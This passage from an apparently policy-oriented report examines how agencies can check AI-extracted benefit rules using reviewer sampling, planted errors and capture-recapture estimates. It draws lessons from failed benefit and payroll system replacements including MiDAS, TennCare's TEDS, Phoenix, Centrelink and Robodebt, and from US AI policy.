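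Reviewers should spend part of their time on rules not marked as risky. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this choice for individual food benefit cases. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their error target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review. When it flagged all detectable errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped because the AI could not detect some types of error at all. The study simulated reviews of cases rather than rules, but a risk ranking of rules will also miss any kind of error its designers did not foresee.

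Reviewing a random sample of low-ranked rules also helps estimate how many errors the ranking misses. If reviewers find no errors in 300 such rules, the calculation for matching test claims gives an upper limit of about 1 percent wrong, or 500 of 50,000 low-ranked rules. This assumes that reviewers recognize every error they read. If they recognize only half, the limit rises to about 1,000.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

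Agencies can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known errors in the rules they review, just as software testers plant errors in a program to evaluate a set of test cases. Planting errors also helps reviewers stay alert. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research showing that people watching for a rare signal detect it less reliably as it becomes rarer and as they watch longer. Better models could therefore make reviewers worse at catching errors, because a reviewer who has just approved 200 correct rules in a row is less likely to notice an error in the next one. Promptly telling reviewers about a planted error they missed may restore their attention. One participant in interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues said an AI's invented citation "snapped me out of it", though the researchers could not tell from the interviews how long the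 effect lasts.

The planted errors should resemble real ones. A wrong amount should be one that Medicare might have set, and a rule with a condition removed should still read naturally. Some of the errors should be omissions. Reviewers who work from a list of rules will miss nearly all of these, and the agency should respond by changing the method instead of blaming the reviewers. The agency also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects every rule will catch every planted error.

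The agency can estimate how many errors remain in the same way as for test cases, but the estimate is rough unless it plants many errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and also find 90 real ones, the agency would estimate that 60 real errors remain. But with only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46 to 74 percent, so the number of real errors remaining could be from about 30 to 105.

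The agency should plant errors only in the reviewers' copy of the extracted rules and never build the new system from that copy, because any planted error that nobody removed would end up in the system.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two people can review the same rules separately, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 15 of the first one's 30, which suggests a catch rate of one half. If that rate holds for all errors, the second reviewer's 25 are half of the total:

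total = 30 × 25 / 15 = 50.

Together they found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different errors, so about 10 remain. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. A standard 95 percent range for the total runs up to about 60, so as many as 20 could remain.

The more serious problem is that both reviewers tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. Suppose the rules contain 100 errors. Thirty are obvious, and each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of catching any one of them. The other 70 are subtle, such as dropped conditions, and the chance is 10 percent. On average the reviewers would get these results:

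| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rules | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Found by both | 19.2 | 0.7 | 19.9 |

The formula gives 31 × 31 / 19.9, or about 48 errors. The reviewers have found 42 between them, so the agency would believe that about 6 remain when the true number is 58. The reviewers did not copy from each other or talk. The large overlap on obvious errors made their catch rate look much higher than it was. In general, if p is the chance that a reviewer catches a given error, the estimate comes out near

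true total × (average of p)² / (average of p²),

which is too low whenever some errors are harder to catch than others. Errors that neither reviewer can see, such as omissions when both have only the list of rules, don't affect the estimate at all. It would still be 50 if the rules lacked another 50 that the old program applies.

The same fluent AI text can also mislead both reviewers in the same way. To reduce this risk, the second reviewer can write down the rule from the code before seeing the AI's version. *Trusting the Tool* notes that making people decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Writing out a rule takes much longer than reading the AI's version, so it makes sense only for the highest-ranked rules.

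Pairing a COBOL programmer with a benefits specialist should also find more errors, but it can make the formula's estimate too high. If the programmer finds mostly dropped conditions and the specialist finds mostly wrong amounts, their lists will hardly overlap, which raises the estimated total. An agency can avoid much of this distortion by having two people with similar skills review a sample of the rules for the estimate, and using mixed pairs for the rest.

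Two approvals of the same rule are weaker evidence than they seem, because reviewers who approve most items will often agree by chance. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people separately judged 60 results from an AI system and agreed on 83.3 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That corresponds to chance agreement of about 74 percent, so most of the agreement would have arisen even if neither person's judgment had depended on the item.

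## What have failed replacements of benefit, tax and payroll systems shown?

The five projects described here are relevant to AI-extracted rules because those rules would go through the same programming, testing and launch. The projects show how an error gets into a new system, who finds it and how long that takes. They don't show how often AI gets a rule wrong, because people wrote the rules in all five systems. Each project began before language models could extract rules from old code.

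*Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that Michigan denied Medicaid to Marie Noon in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, although she was eligible. The state reversed the decision after she pushed back for months. Noon takes eight medications a day and paid hundreds of dollars for them herself, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*. An outsider can't tell from such a denial whether a person or a model wrote the rule behind it. To trace the denial to AI extraction, an investigator would need the agency's records of how it got its rules.

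### Rules that departed from the law

Colorado launched a statewide system for Medicaid, food aid and other benefits in 2004. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron reported that the system's programmers had mistranslated hundreds of rules into code. One incorrectly coded rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law.

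The code included a condition that the law lacked, which is the reverse of dropping one. This error is just as hard to spot, because many kinds of Medicaid coverage do have income and asset limits, so a rule that includes them looks normal. The dollar amounts that Claude Code invented in the Medicare test were plausible in much the same way.

In 2008 Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the US Department of Agriculture for errors in processing food aid, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Wrong rules were probably not the only cause, because a moderately complex application could take a county worker through 80 screens, and workers had to copy data between screens by hand.

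The system was still causing problems two decades after its launch. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2025), an advocacy group, reported that many people lost Medicaid because the system failed to recognize documents they had submitted. It also cited a 2023 audit of people the state had turned down for failing to provide information, more than 85 percent of whom had never learned what was missing. Legislation from the Colorado General Assembly now calls for replacing the technology with separate modules built on open standards.

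Michigan's unemployment agency made a more damaging mistake. Its computer system, MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, meaning intentional misrepresentation. When MiDAS found a conflict in the records, it sent out a questionnaire, and in many cases it then decided, without any employee's judgment, that the claimant had committed fraud.

A conflict between two records means that at least one of them is wrong, but not that the claimant lied. Software that treats a conflict as fraud has in effect dropped the condition that the false statement must be deliberate. Programmers may have misread the law, or managers may have wanted the faster procedure, but the effect on claimants was the same.

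A review of cases that the computer had decided found errors in 93 percent of them, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Rare errors are hard to find by sampling, but this one was everywhere. If someone at the agency had examined five of these decisions at random, the chance of finding all five correct would have been

0.07⁵ ≈ 0.0000017,

or about 1 in 600,000. One afternoon of reading case files would have exposed the problem. Yet the agency didn't promise until the fall of 2015 that employees would double-check the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The questionable decisions went back to 2013.

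The agency also had a financial reason not to look. A state fund collects the penalties and interest from people accused of fraud. Michigan Public (2016) reported that these payments grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. An agency's accountants may notice a wrong rule that loses money, but if the rule brings money in, the people it harms have to report the problem.

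In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. It had reversed about 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The rate is much lower than 93 percent, probably because this larger group included cases in which employees had taken part. Some claimants had waited four years for a correction.

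The fraud function in MiDAS, which had earlier accused too many people, later lacked rules for some kinds of fraud. During the pandemic, Congress created new unemployment benefits with their own conditions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged that nobody had programmed MiDAS to decide on fraud specific to these claims, such as submitting false documents to qualify. As a result, the system couldn't impose the related penalties either.

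Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that state auditors also found the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4 percent of the time, partly because of incorrect programming. The auditors estimated that the agency might have missed $840 million in penalties. Correcting one fault in a set of rules is therefore weak evidence that the other rules are right, even after years of lawsuits, audits and press coverage.

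### Correct rules that never received the right data

Tennessee's case is the best documented of the five because it went to trial. The state's Medicaid program, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In spring 2019 it launched a new eligibility system, TEDS, which Deloitte designed and built. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

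Tennessee has more than 40 categories of eligibility, and the category determines how much of a person's income counts. Two of them cover people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for disabled or elderly people with little money. People in the first, "disabled adult children," became disabled before age 22 and later lost SSI, for example because they began receiving Social Security benefits on a parent's record. TennCare ignores their Social Security income. For people in the second, named after the Pickle Amendment, it ignores only the cost-of-living increases in Social Security since they lost SSI.

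Suppose the monthly income limit is $950 and a man receives $1,300 from Social Security, of which $250 comes from such increases. (The amounts are invented.) The two rules give these results:

| Category | Income that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | 1,300 − 250 = $1,050 | Not eligible |
| Disabled adult child | 1,300 − 1,300 = $0 | Eligible |

Both rules are correct. But if the system puts the man in the wrong category and doesn't check the other one, he loses his health insurance. This happened to Michael Hill, one of the plaintiffs. When TennCare moved his data into TEDS in January 2019, TEDS put him in the Pickle category and then found his income too high. His sister and a legal aid group filed several appeals, and TennCare put him in the right category in April 2020.

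One cause was that TEDS lacked the indicators in the Social Security Administration's data for disabled adult children and for certain disabled widows and widowers. According to the court, TennCare did not properly load these indicators into TEDS until April 2023, about four years after the launch. Until then, employees had to look for them elsewhere in the data, and they did not always do so. TennCare also waited until September 2023 to add questions about past SSI payments to its forms, although enrollees' answers could have supplied the missing information.

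TennCare argued that TEDS had always been designed to check every category, and that the errors came from bad data, employees and other defects. The court rejected this defense because TennCare was responsible for all of these causes. The distinction still matters for testing, because a tester who reads the rules for disabled adult children will find nothing wrong, and a test case with the flag already set will pass. The error appears only when someone runs a real record through the whole process, from the incoming data to the decision.

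Neither of the two systems that TEDS replaced could decide eligibility automatically. Employees made those decisions, so TennCare had no automated decisions to compare with those of TEDS. Extracting rules from the old code, with or without AI, would have missed much of what those employees knew. But TennCare could have compared people's coverage before and after the move and reviewed the case of everyone the new system was about to remove from coverage.

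The conversion also produced wrong data about households. DiJuana Davis's family had the same case number in the old system as another family, so the conversion merged the two. TennCare then sent the Davis family's mail to the wrong address, got no reply, and ended coverage for Davis and her five children in August 2019. She had to forgo surgery that TennCare had already approved. Pradhan and Liss, in *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*, quote a legal declaration in which a TennCare official said that TennCare and Deloitte had designed the conversion rules together. The declaration also mentioned a worker's typing error from 2017.

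TennCare could not tell which other families it had sorted wrongly, and it relied on enrollees to appeal or apply again. That could hardly work for people in Davis's position, because the error that ended her coverage also sent the warning letter to someone else.

Between March 2019 and October 2022, enrollees filed 88,604 timely appeals against terminations and similar decisions. TennCare resolved 74,629 of them, or 84 percent, in the enrollee's favor without a hearing. Some of those enrollees probably just sent in missing documents, so the figure isn't a count of the times TEDS applied a wrong rule. It also leaves out people who never received a letter or who gave up.

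Even 74,629 appeals can be a small share of an agency's work. Before the pandemic, TennCare processed about 300,000 renewals and other eligibility checks a month, or 3.6 million a year. If all the appeals had come from a single year and each had involved a wrong decision, the error rate would have been about 2 percent, and a test report showing 98 percent agreement might have looked like a success.

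TennCare suspended annual renewals and most terminations from March 2020 to April 2023 because of the pandemic, so the missing flags did less harm than they would have in normal years.

The enrollees did not ask for damages, and the court postponed the question of whether Tennessee could afford the changes it might order. Liss and Pradhan (2024), in *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*, found that 25 states had awarded Deloitte contracts for eligibility systems, worth at least $6 billion in total, and that correcting errors in such systems can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. States often pay for corrections on top of the original contract, which can slow the repairs. Before hiring a contractor, an agency should therefore settle who pays when a rule turns out to be wrong.

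### Missing functions and a canceled pilot

In 2016, Canada's federal government replaced its 40-year-old payroll system with Phoenix, commercial software adapted by IBM. Phoenix had to pay 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The Auditor General's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes how Phoenix went live with known faults.

The trouble began with the budget. The government had approved C$155 million in 2009 to build and launch the software, but in 2012 IBM said it would cost C$274 million. The executives in charge reduced the work to fit the budget instead of asking for more money, and removed or postponed more than 100 important functions. One was retroactive pay, which the government owes, for example, when someone has temporarily filled a superior's job.

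The executives knew that Phoenix lacked these rules and planned to add them once all departments had switched. Nobody had misread or overlooked the rules. Meanwhile, employees continued to earn retroactive pay, and the requests piled up.

The department responsible for Phoenix had listed 984 functions that the system needed at launch. The auditors examined 111:

| Status at launch | Functions |
|---|---|
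| Missing | 30 |
| Present, but had failed testing | About 16 |
| Present, and had not failed testing | About 65 |

About 41 percent of these functions were either missing or had failed their last test. The department did not retest the ones that failed, and it never tested Phoenix as a whole. Pay advisors, who process pay and correct errors, did not complete their final tests.

A pilot in one department, the last test before the launch, could still have revealed the problems before they affected anyone's pay, because the old system would have continued to issue the payments. In June 2015 the executives canceled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. They should have postponed the launch instead. The IRS, by contrast, kept its old tax engine for another filing season when it found that the new one wasn't ready.

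Phoenix went live in 34 departments in February 2016 and in the other 67 in April. The original plan had left seven months between the two launches, which would have given the first group time to report problems. The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the first launch and did not test it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix was to keep running while staff fixed the problems.

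The share of employees with an error in their pay rose from about 30 percent in April 2016 to 51 percent a year later. By the end of June 2017, uncorrected overpayments and underpayments totaled over C$520 million. That averages about C$1,800 per employee, although the errors were unevenly spread. More than 494,500 pay requests were waiting. The auditors expected the repairs to take years and cost many millions of dollars.

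The government had also cut the number of people who could have corrected the errors. To save about C$70 million a year, it eliminated some 1,200 pay advisor positions and replaced them with 460 at a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It moved the work there between 2012 and early 2016, before Phoenix had paid anyone. About 800 advisors remained in departments that did not use the center. The expected savings depended on Phoenix automating work that people had done by hand, but the executives did not recalculate the savings after removing some of that automation.

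An agency that uses AI to extract rules could easily repeat this mistake. Like the clerks in the invented benefits agency, the advisors corrected the old system's errors, so even a faithful copy would have needed them.

### A calculator that never replaced the old one

Australia's project failed differently. In 2019 the government hired the IT company Infosys to build a new calculator for Centrelink, which pays the country's welfare benefits. The calculator was to decide who was eligible and how much to pay, replacing rules in a 40-year-old mainframe system. The wider overhaul it belonged to took seven years, cost more than A$1.58 billion and ended before the calculator was ready, according to iTnews' *WPIT overhaul ends after 7 years, but critical Centrelink system delayed*.

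This project is the closest of the five to rule extraction, because the developers spent seven months redesigning the old solution and separating out its business rules before they started to build. *Infosys proves new Centrelink entitlements calculation engine works*, published by iTnews, reports that they built more than 12,500 rules in the first phase and ran 52 customer scenarios, or one for about every 240 rules. One scenario can use many rules, but 52 are far too few to test both sides of every condition. The scenarios could show that the design worked, which was the agency's aim, but not that the rules were right.

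In November 2022 the agency began running the calculator on age pension claims in what it called shadow mode, according to iTnews' *Centrelink's Pega-based payments engine is live*. The old system performed the same calculations, and the agency still used the old system's results. By late June 2023 the new calculator had processed only 784 claims, iTnews' *Centrelink's scrapped $191m ECE had processed just 784 claims* reported.

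Suppose that the old and new results matched on all 784. If the claims were a random sample, differences could still have affected up to

1 − 0.05^(1/784) ≈ 0.0038

of similar claims at 95 percent confidence, or about 1 in 260. And the result would have applied only to the age pension, one of many payments that Centrelink administers.

The main complaint was about speed, not wrong amounts. A parliamentary committee heard that the calculator took minutes to do what the old system did in seconds, according to *Infosys cops further public hit over Centrelink engine rejection* (2023). In July 2023 the government abandoned the calculator and wrote off its value. The minister responsible, Bill Shorten, put the spending at A$191 million over four years and said there was "nothing to show for it", as iTnews' *Gov writes off Centrelink calculation engine project after $191m spent* reported. That is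 about A$244,000 for each claim the calculator processed.

The rules may not have been the obstacle. About a year before the write-off, the agency tried software from another company, SecureFast, and found that it calculated complex real cases accurately and much faster, according to documents described in InnovationAus' *Millions spent on dud welfare calculator despite local option*. A trial is much easier than a full system, but the result suggests that the choice of platform caused much of the delay.

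This was the least harmful of the five failures for claimants, because the old system still determined payments and an error in the new calculator could not change anyone's pension. The Australian National Audit Office had found that the agency managed the risks to correct payment in the existing system and the risks of adapting it during the redevelopment. But it also found that the agency did not monitor the system's running costs, so it would have been hard to estimate how much a replacement could save.

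### Which checks would have caught these errors

The five projects failed for different reasons, and a check that would have exposed one error could easily have missed another. The middle column of this table gives a check that would probably have worked, and the last column gives one that probably would not have.

| Error | Would probably catch it | Would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule misread:** Colorado applied unlawful limits to cancer patients | Deriving the rules a second time from the statute | Testing the code against the programmers' own specification |
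| **Rule misread:** Michigan treated conflicting records as fraud | Reading a few random decisions | Proving that the code matches the specification |
| **Rule left out:** Michigan had no rules for fraud specific to pandemic benefits | Matching a list of rules from policy with the code | Testing only the rules already in the system |
| **Data missing:** Tennessee did not load its flags for disabled adult children | Running real records through the whole system | Test records with the flag already set |
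| **Data converted wrongly:** Tennessee merged two families | Comparing households and addresses before and after | Any comparison of rules alone |
| **Rule left out, testing cut short:** Canada launched without retroactive pay | A pilot, and the list of required functions | Any check that managers can ignore |
| **Poor performance:** Australia's calculator was too slow | An early speed test with realistic numbers of claims | Comparing results on a few claims |

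A second reading of the law would have helped in Colorado, but only if the readers used Colorado's law. In Tennessee, Medicaid for uninsured people with breast or cervical cancer has an income limit but no asset limit. A model that fills gaps with information about other states could make the same kind of error as Colorado's programmers.

Differential testing is less prominent in the table than in the tests of COBOL against Java. It needs an old program that makes the same decision as the new one. TennCare's old software left the decision to employees. Michigan's pandemic benefits were new, so no older program could have contained their rules. Before planning such tests, an agency should find out which decisions its old code makes. For other decisions, testers need to compare the new program's decisions with employees' past decisions, which also contain mistakes.

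In the two Tennessee examples, perfectly faithful rules would have made no difference, because the system applied them to incomplete or mixed-up records. An agency could spend its whole testing budget on comparing extracted rules with old code and still cut off people like Davis. It can find many conversion errors cheaply, without knowing any law, by checking that every person in the old records appears exactly once in the new ones, with the same address, household and type of coverage, unless someone can explain the change.

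Phoenix is the hardest case for any method of checking because the executives already knew about many of the faults. More test cases would have found more defects, but the executives needed a rule for when to switch to the new system, one that somebody outside the project could enforce. The department did not tell the Treasury Board, which had approved the budget, that it had removed functions from the system.

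Keeping experienced staff would have helped in most of these cases. In Michigan, employees could have judged whether claimants had acted deliberately, and in Canada, pay advisors could have corrected errors faster. Tennessee still had its employees, but they often didn't know where to find the missing flags, so staff also need to be told what the new system gets wrong. An agency that counts on savings from staff cuts should delay them until the new system has run for a full year without a growing backlog.

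### Why successful conversions are harder to learn from

The conversion of the Medicare pricers to Java, by contrast, was complete by January 2022. The completion date alone doesn't show how the Medicare agency compared the Java version with the original, how many differences it found or which ones it accepted, so it isn't evidence for any particular method of testing.

The task was also easier than most of the others. A pricer only calculates payments, which suits differential testing, while TEDS had to combine records from several agencies, sort people into households and choose among more than 40 categories. A hospital's billing staff may also notice a wrong payment, whereas a Medicaid enrollee may learn of an error only when a pharmacy turns them away.

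Failed replacements are much better documented than successful ones. The Tennessee ruling is 116 pages long and draws on a five-day trial and hundreds of exhibits, none of which would exist if TEDS had worked. Canada's auditors could obtain test results and briefing notes that a department would rarely publish. An agency whose conversion goes well has little reason to publish its list of differences, and some conversions that look successful may contain errors that nobody has found.

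This makes it impossible to calculate from these cases how often replacements fail, and it weakens conclusions about causes. Phoenix's executives canceled a pilot and the launch went badly, but other projects may have skipped a pilot and gone well without anyone writing about them. To find out how much a pilot reduces the risk, researchers would also need test records from successful conversions. Agencies could provide these with little effort by publishing, for each conversion, how many cases they compared, what differences they found and why they accepted any of them.

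## How does a plausible wrong rule become the official one?

When a wrong rule gets past the checks, people base other work on it, and all of that work makes the rule look better supported. Suppose the rules extracted from the invented benefits program omit the exception for survivors, so a survivor with another pension would get 650 instead of 800. The faulty rule, "subtract any other pension from the benefit", is short and clear, and nothing about it looks wrong.

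### From draft to official rule

First, a reviewer approves the rule. The draft may have included a note that two models disagreed about survivors, but such notes easily get lost when someone copies the rule into the approved list.

Testers then write test cases from that list. They work out that this survivor should get 650. The new system pays 650, so the test passes. The old program would have paid 800, but nobody ran it on this case.

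Next, the rule goes into the staff manual and the training course. A clerk who remembers that survivors used to keep everything may assume the law has changed, and new clerks know only the manual. Finally, the agency switches off the old program. An auditor who later compares the new system with the manual will find they agree, because both contain the wrong rule.

| Step | What it adds to the files | Independent evidence that becomes harder to get |
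|---|---|---|
| A reviewer approves the draft | A signature | Notes about doubts and disagreements |
| Testers write cases from the rule | A passed test | The old program's answer, unless somebody asks for it |
| The manual and training repeat the rule | A page that staff can cite | Staff's memory of how such claims used to turn out |
| The agency switches off the old program | A completed project | Any new comparison with the old results |

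By the end, the approved list, the test, the manual and the new system all support the rule, but all four are based on the same draft. Suppose 100 of 1,000 extracted rules are wrong. If a check against the old program catches 80 of them, 20 of the 920 rules that pass are wrong, or about 2 percent. If the only tests come from the rules themselves, all 1,000 can pass, and 10 percent of them will still be wrong.

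### Robodebt

The best-documented case of a wrong calculation in official use is Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2020 to recover welfare overpayments. Its central rule came from a new policy rather than old code, and it did not use a language model. But a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later established what officials knew and when.

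Australian law bases these payments on a person's income in each fortnight, but Robodebt used the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. If people did not explain the difference between the employer's figure and their own, the department divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as their income for each one. It could then demand repayment and add a 10 percent penalty.

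Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 between July and December, then claims benefits for 13 fortnights without any earnings. Her employer has listed her as employed for the whole tax year. Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Income per fortnight on benefits | Overpayment for 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
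| Her real income | A$0 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 | 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200 |

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert who wrote a report for the commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that it is least suitable for people with irregular work and for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

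The department had rarely used averaging before, and usually only with the person's agreement and other evidence that the average was close to their real income. Robodebt kept the calculation and removed these safeguards. The result was much like an extracted rule that is missing a condition, and it was easy to defend in the same way. Officials could call averaging a long-standing practice, and the proposal that went to ministers promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

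There was plenty of evidence against the rule. This table draws on the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

| Date | Evidence | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Legal advice that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | Removed mentions of averaging from the proposal |
| 2014 | An internal analysis in which just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount calculated by hand | Continued to develop the scheme |
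| May–June 2015 | A pilot in which about 60 percent of people did not respond | Did not send the draft report on it to the head of the department |
| 2017 | An investigation by the Ombudsman, who examines complaints about government | Misled the Ombudsman's office |
| 2018 | Unfavorable draft advice from a law firm | Paid the firm but never had the advice finalized |
| March 2019 | Draft advice from government lawyers that a woman challenging her debt had good prospects | Took five months to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion |
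| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General's opinion | Gave it to the minister five weeks later, and stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

Frontline staff had noticed the problem too. One whistleblower reported that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided.

The scheme closed on June 30, 2020. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Individual responsibility took much longer to investigate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its report on six people whom the royal commission had referred for investigation, in March 2026.

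Robodebt is a poor guide to how an agency would treat an honest extraction error, because several senior officials knew about the legal problem and concealed it. Calo and Citron (2021) write in *The Automated Administrative State* that programmers have put wrong rules into benefits systems more often through mistakes or inattention than on purpose. An honest agency would probably correct an error sooner once it knew about it, but it might take longer to find out, because nobody would have known the rule was new and so no lawyer would have warned against it.

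### Why appeals can leave the rule unchanged

People appeal when they suspect a mistake. A survivor who receives 650 may never have heard of the exception, and the agency's letter, manual and helpline all give the same explanation. People who wrongly receive nothing may not appear in any report on payments, the risk the Social Security technologist described to Kelly.

Suppose the missing exception affects 300 survivors. If 30 of them suspect a mistake and six of those appeal, the agency may correct six payments and continue to underpay the other 294. Six appeals are also easy to overlook. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal made about 13,000 decisions a year on welfare payments, so six would be about one in 2,200.

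A tribunal often agreed with Robodebt's victims, but its decisions did not stop the government from basing debts on averaging. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a professor who sat on the tribunal, made the first of his five rulings that such debts were unlawful. Tribunal members were not satisfied by averaging in 431 cases and accepted it in 114, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. A minister's interview, published as the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the number of adverse decisions at 424. The government went on using averaging for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

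It could do so because a decision at this level settled only one person's debt. The department did not appeal against Carney's rulings, and an appeal would have made the legal question public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews told the royal commission that she had never read the key ruling and that staff could not read all 13,000 decisions.

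Going to court did not produce a quick answer either. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court on February 4, 2019, and the department recalculated it five days later. The royal commission concluded that the department's strategy was to avoid a judgment on averaging. An agency can correct every case that reaches a judge this way and still apply the same rule to everyone else.

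A wrong rule can take a long time to correct even after it becomes public knowledge. According to Citron's *Technological Due Process*, Colorado took about two years to remove its unlawful limits on Medicaid for cancer patients, despite newspaper reports.

### Does a rule found only in code have legal force?

A rule in code determines what people receive, but this doesn't make it law. An agency that refuses a claim must be able to cite a statute or regulation that supports the refusal. Using a rule for years doesn't give it that legal basis, as the Australian government's repayments after Robodebt show.

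In the US, an agency generally has to publish a proposal and invite comments before it creates a binding rule. Federal law exempts interpretations, general statements of policy and rules of procedure. An agency might defend a rounding convention that exists only in its code as one of these, but it could hardly do the same for an income limit that Congress never enacted.

Citron argues that software escapes two kinds of legal protection. If an agency decides a case on a person's own circumstances, that person is entitled to notice and a chance to be heard. If it makes a general rule, individuals usually have no right to a hearing, but the public can take part in making the rule. When programmers change a rule while coding it, they make new policy without public comment, and the person affected sees only an individual decision.

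Citron gives the example of a woman in Colorado who stays with her sister for two weeks after losing her apartment, then lives on the street. Under federal food aid rules, she should count as homeless, which can increase her benefit. If the software doesn't classify her as homeless, she can't tell whether a worker entered the wrong facts or the code wrongly excludes people who have stayed with relatives. She would need different evidence to challenge each mistake.

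Proper notice has to tell people what the agency is deciding, what evidence it has and how it reaches the decision. A useful letter to the survivor in the invented program would give more than the final benefit of 650. It would explain that the agency limited the base amount of 900 to 800, then subtracted 150 for another pension, and would cite the legal basis for each step. The survivor, or an adviser who knows the exception, could then see which step to dispute. To produce such letters, the system needs an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Citron reports that the designers of the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas left out audit trails.

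A hearing may not help if the hearing officer assumes the computer is right. An expert could examine the code, but US courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by weighing its cost against its likely benefit. If the examination costs $50,000 and the survivor loses $1,800 a year, it looks far too expensive for one case. But if the same rule underpays 300 people by the same amount, correcting it is worth $540,000 a year to them. A court that considers one person at a time may never compare the cost of the examination with that total.

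After the royal commission reported, Australian debt letters still gave little information about why or how a person had come to owe money, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

### What US policy on AI requires in 2026

The main US policy on federal agencies' use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for deciding who can receive or keep a federal benefit.

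Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its likely effects and have the assessment reviewed by someone who did not help develop the AI. They must also monitor its results, train its operators, provide human oversight and collect feedback. People affected must have access to a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate. An agency that doesn't meet these requirements and has no waiver must stop using the AI.

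It is unclear whether this covers AI that only extracts rules. The new system that programmers build may contain no AI, and OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". OMB also notes that AI can be part of a process for making important decisions without its output being a principal basis for them. An agency could argue that a person approved the rules and the AI only helped write them.

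The requirements probably apply when the agency relies on the AI's rules without thoroughly checking them, because those rules then determine every later payment. OMB also states that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight, so a reviewer's signature should not be enough to exempt the agency. But the memorandum doesn't address this case directly, and an agency that wants to avoid the extra work could argue that the requirements don't apply.

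The requirements took full effect on April 3, 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that month that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy had moved some uses, none involving benefit rules, out of the high-impact category. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the Medicare agency, was among the agencies that had not published an updated list.

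Even full compliance with the memorandum would leave gaps. It covers federal agencies, so it doesn't directly bind the states that decide who gets Medicaid or food aid. It also doesn't require agencies to record the source of each extracted rule or recalculate past cases after a correction. Robodebt shows that a right to appeal can't replace either practice.

### Could extraction make the rules more open?

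Old programs already apply rules that no member of the public has seen, and some of those rules are wrong. Nobody outside the agency can object to the missing minus sign in the invented program while it appears only in a field definition. Once an AI has described its effect in words, a lawyer or a benefits adviser can see the problem. Waiting for a perfect method before extracting any rules would keep such faults hidden for longer.

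This is a good argument for extracting rules and showing them to people, but a weaker one for putting them into a new system before anyone has checked them. Staff may have learned to work around the old program's faults, but they won't yet have a workaround for a new error. An agency could get much of the benefit by publishing the extracted rules while the old program keeps making payments.

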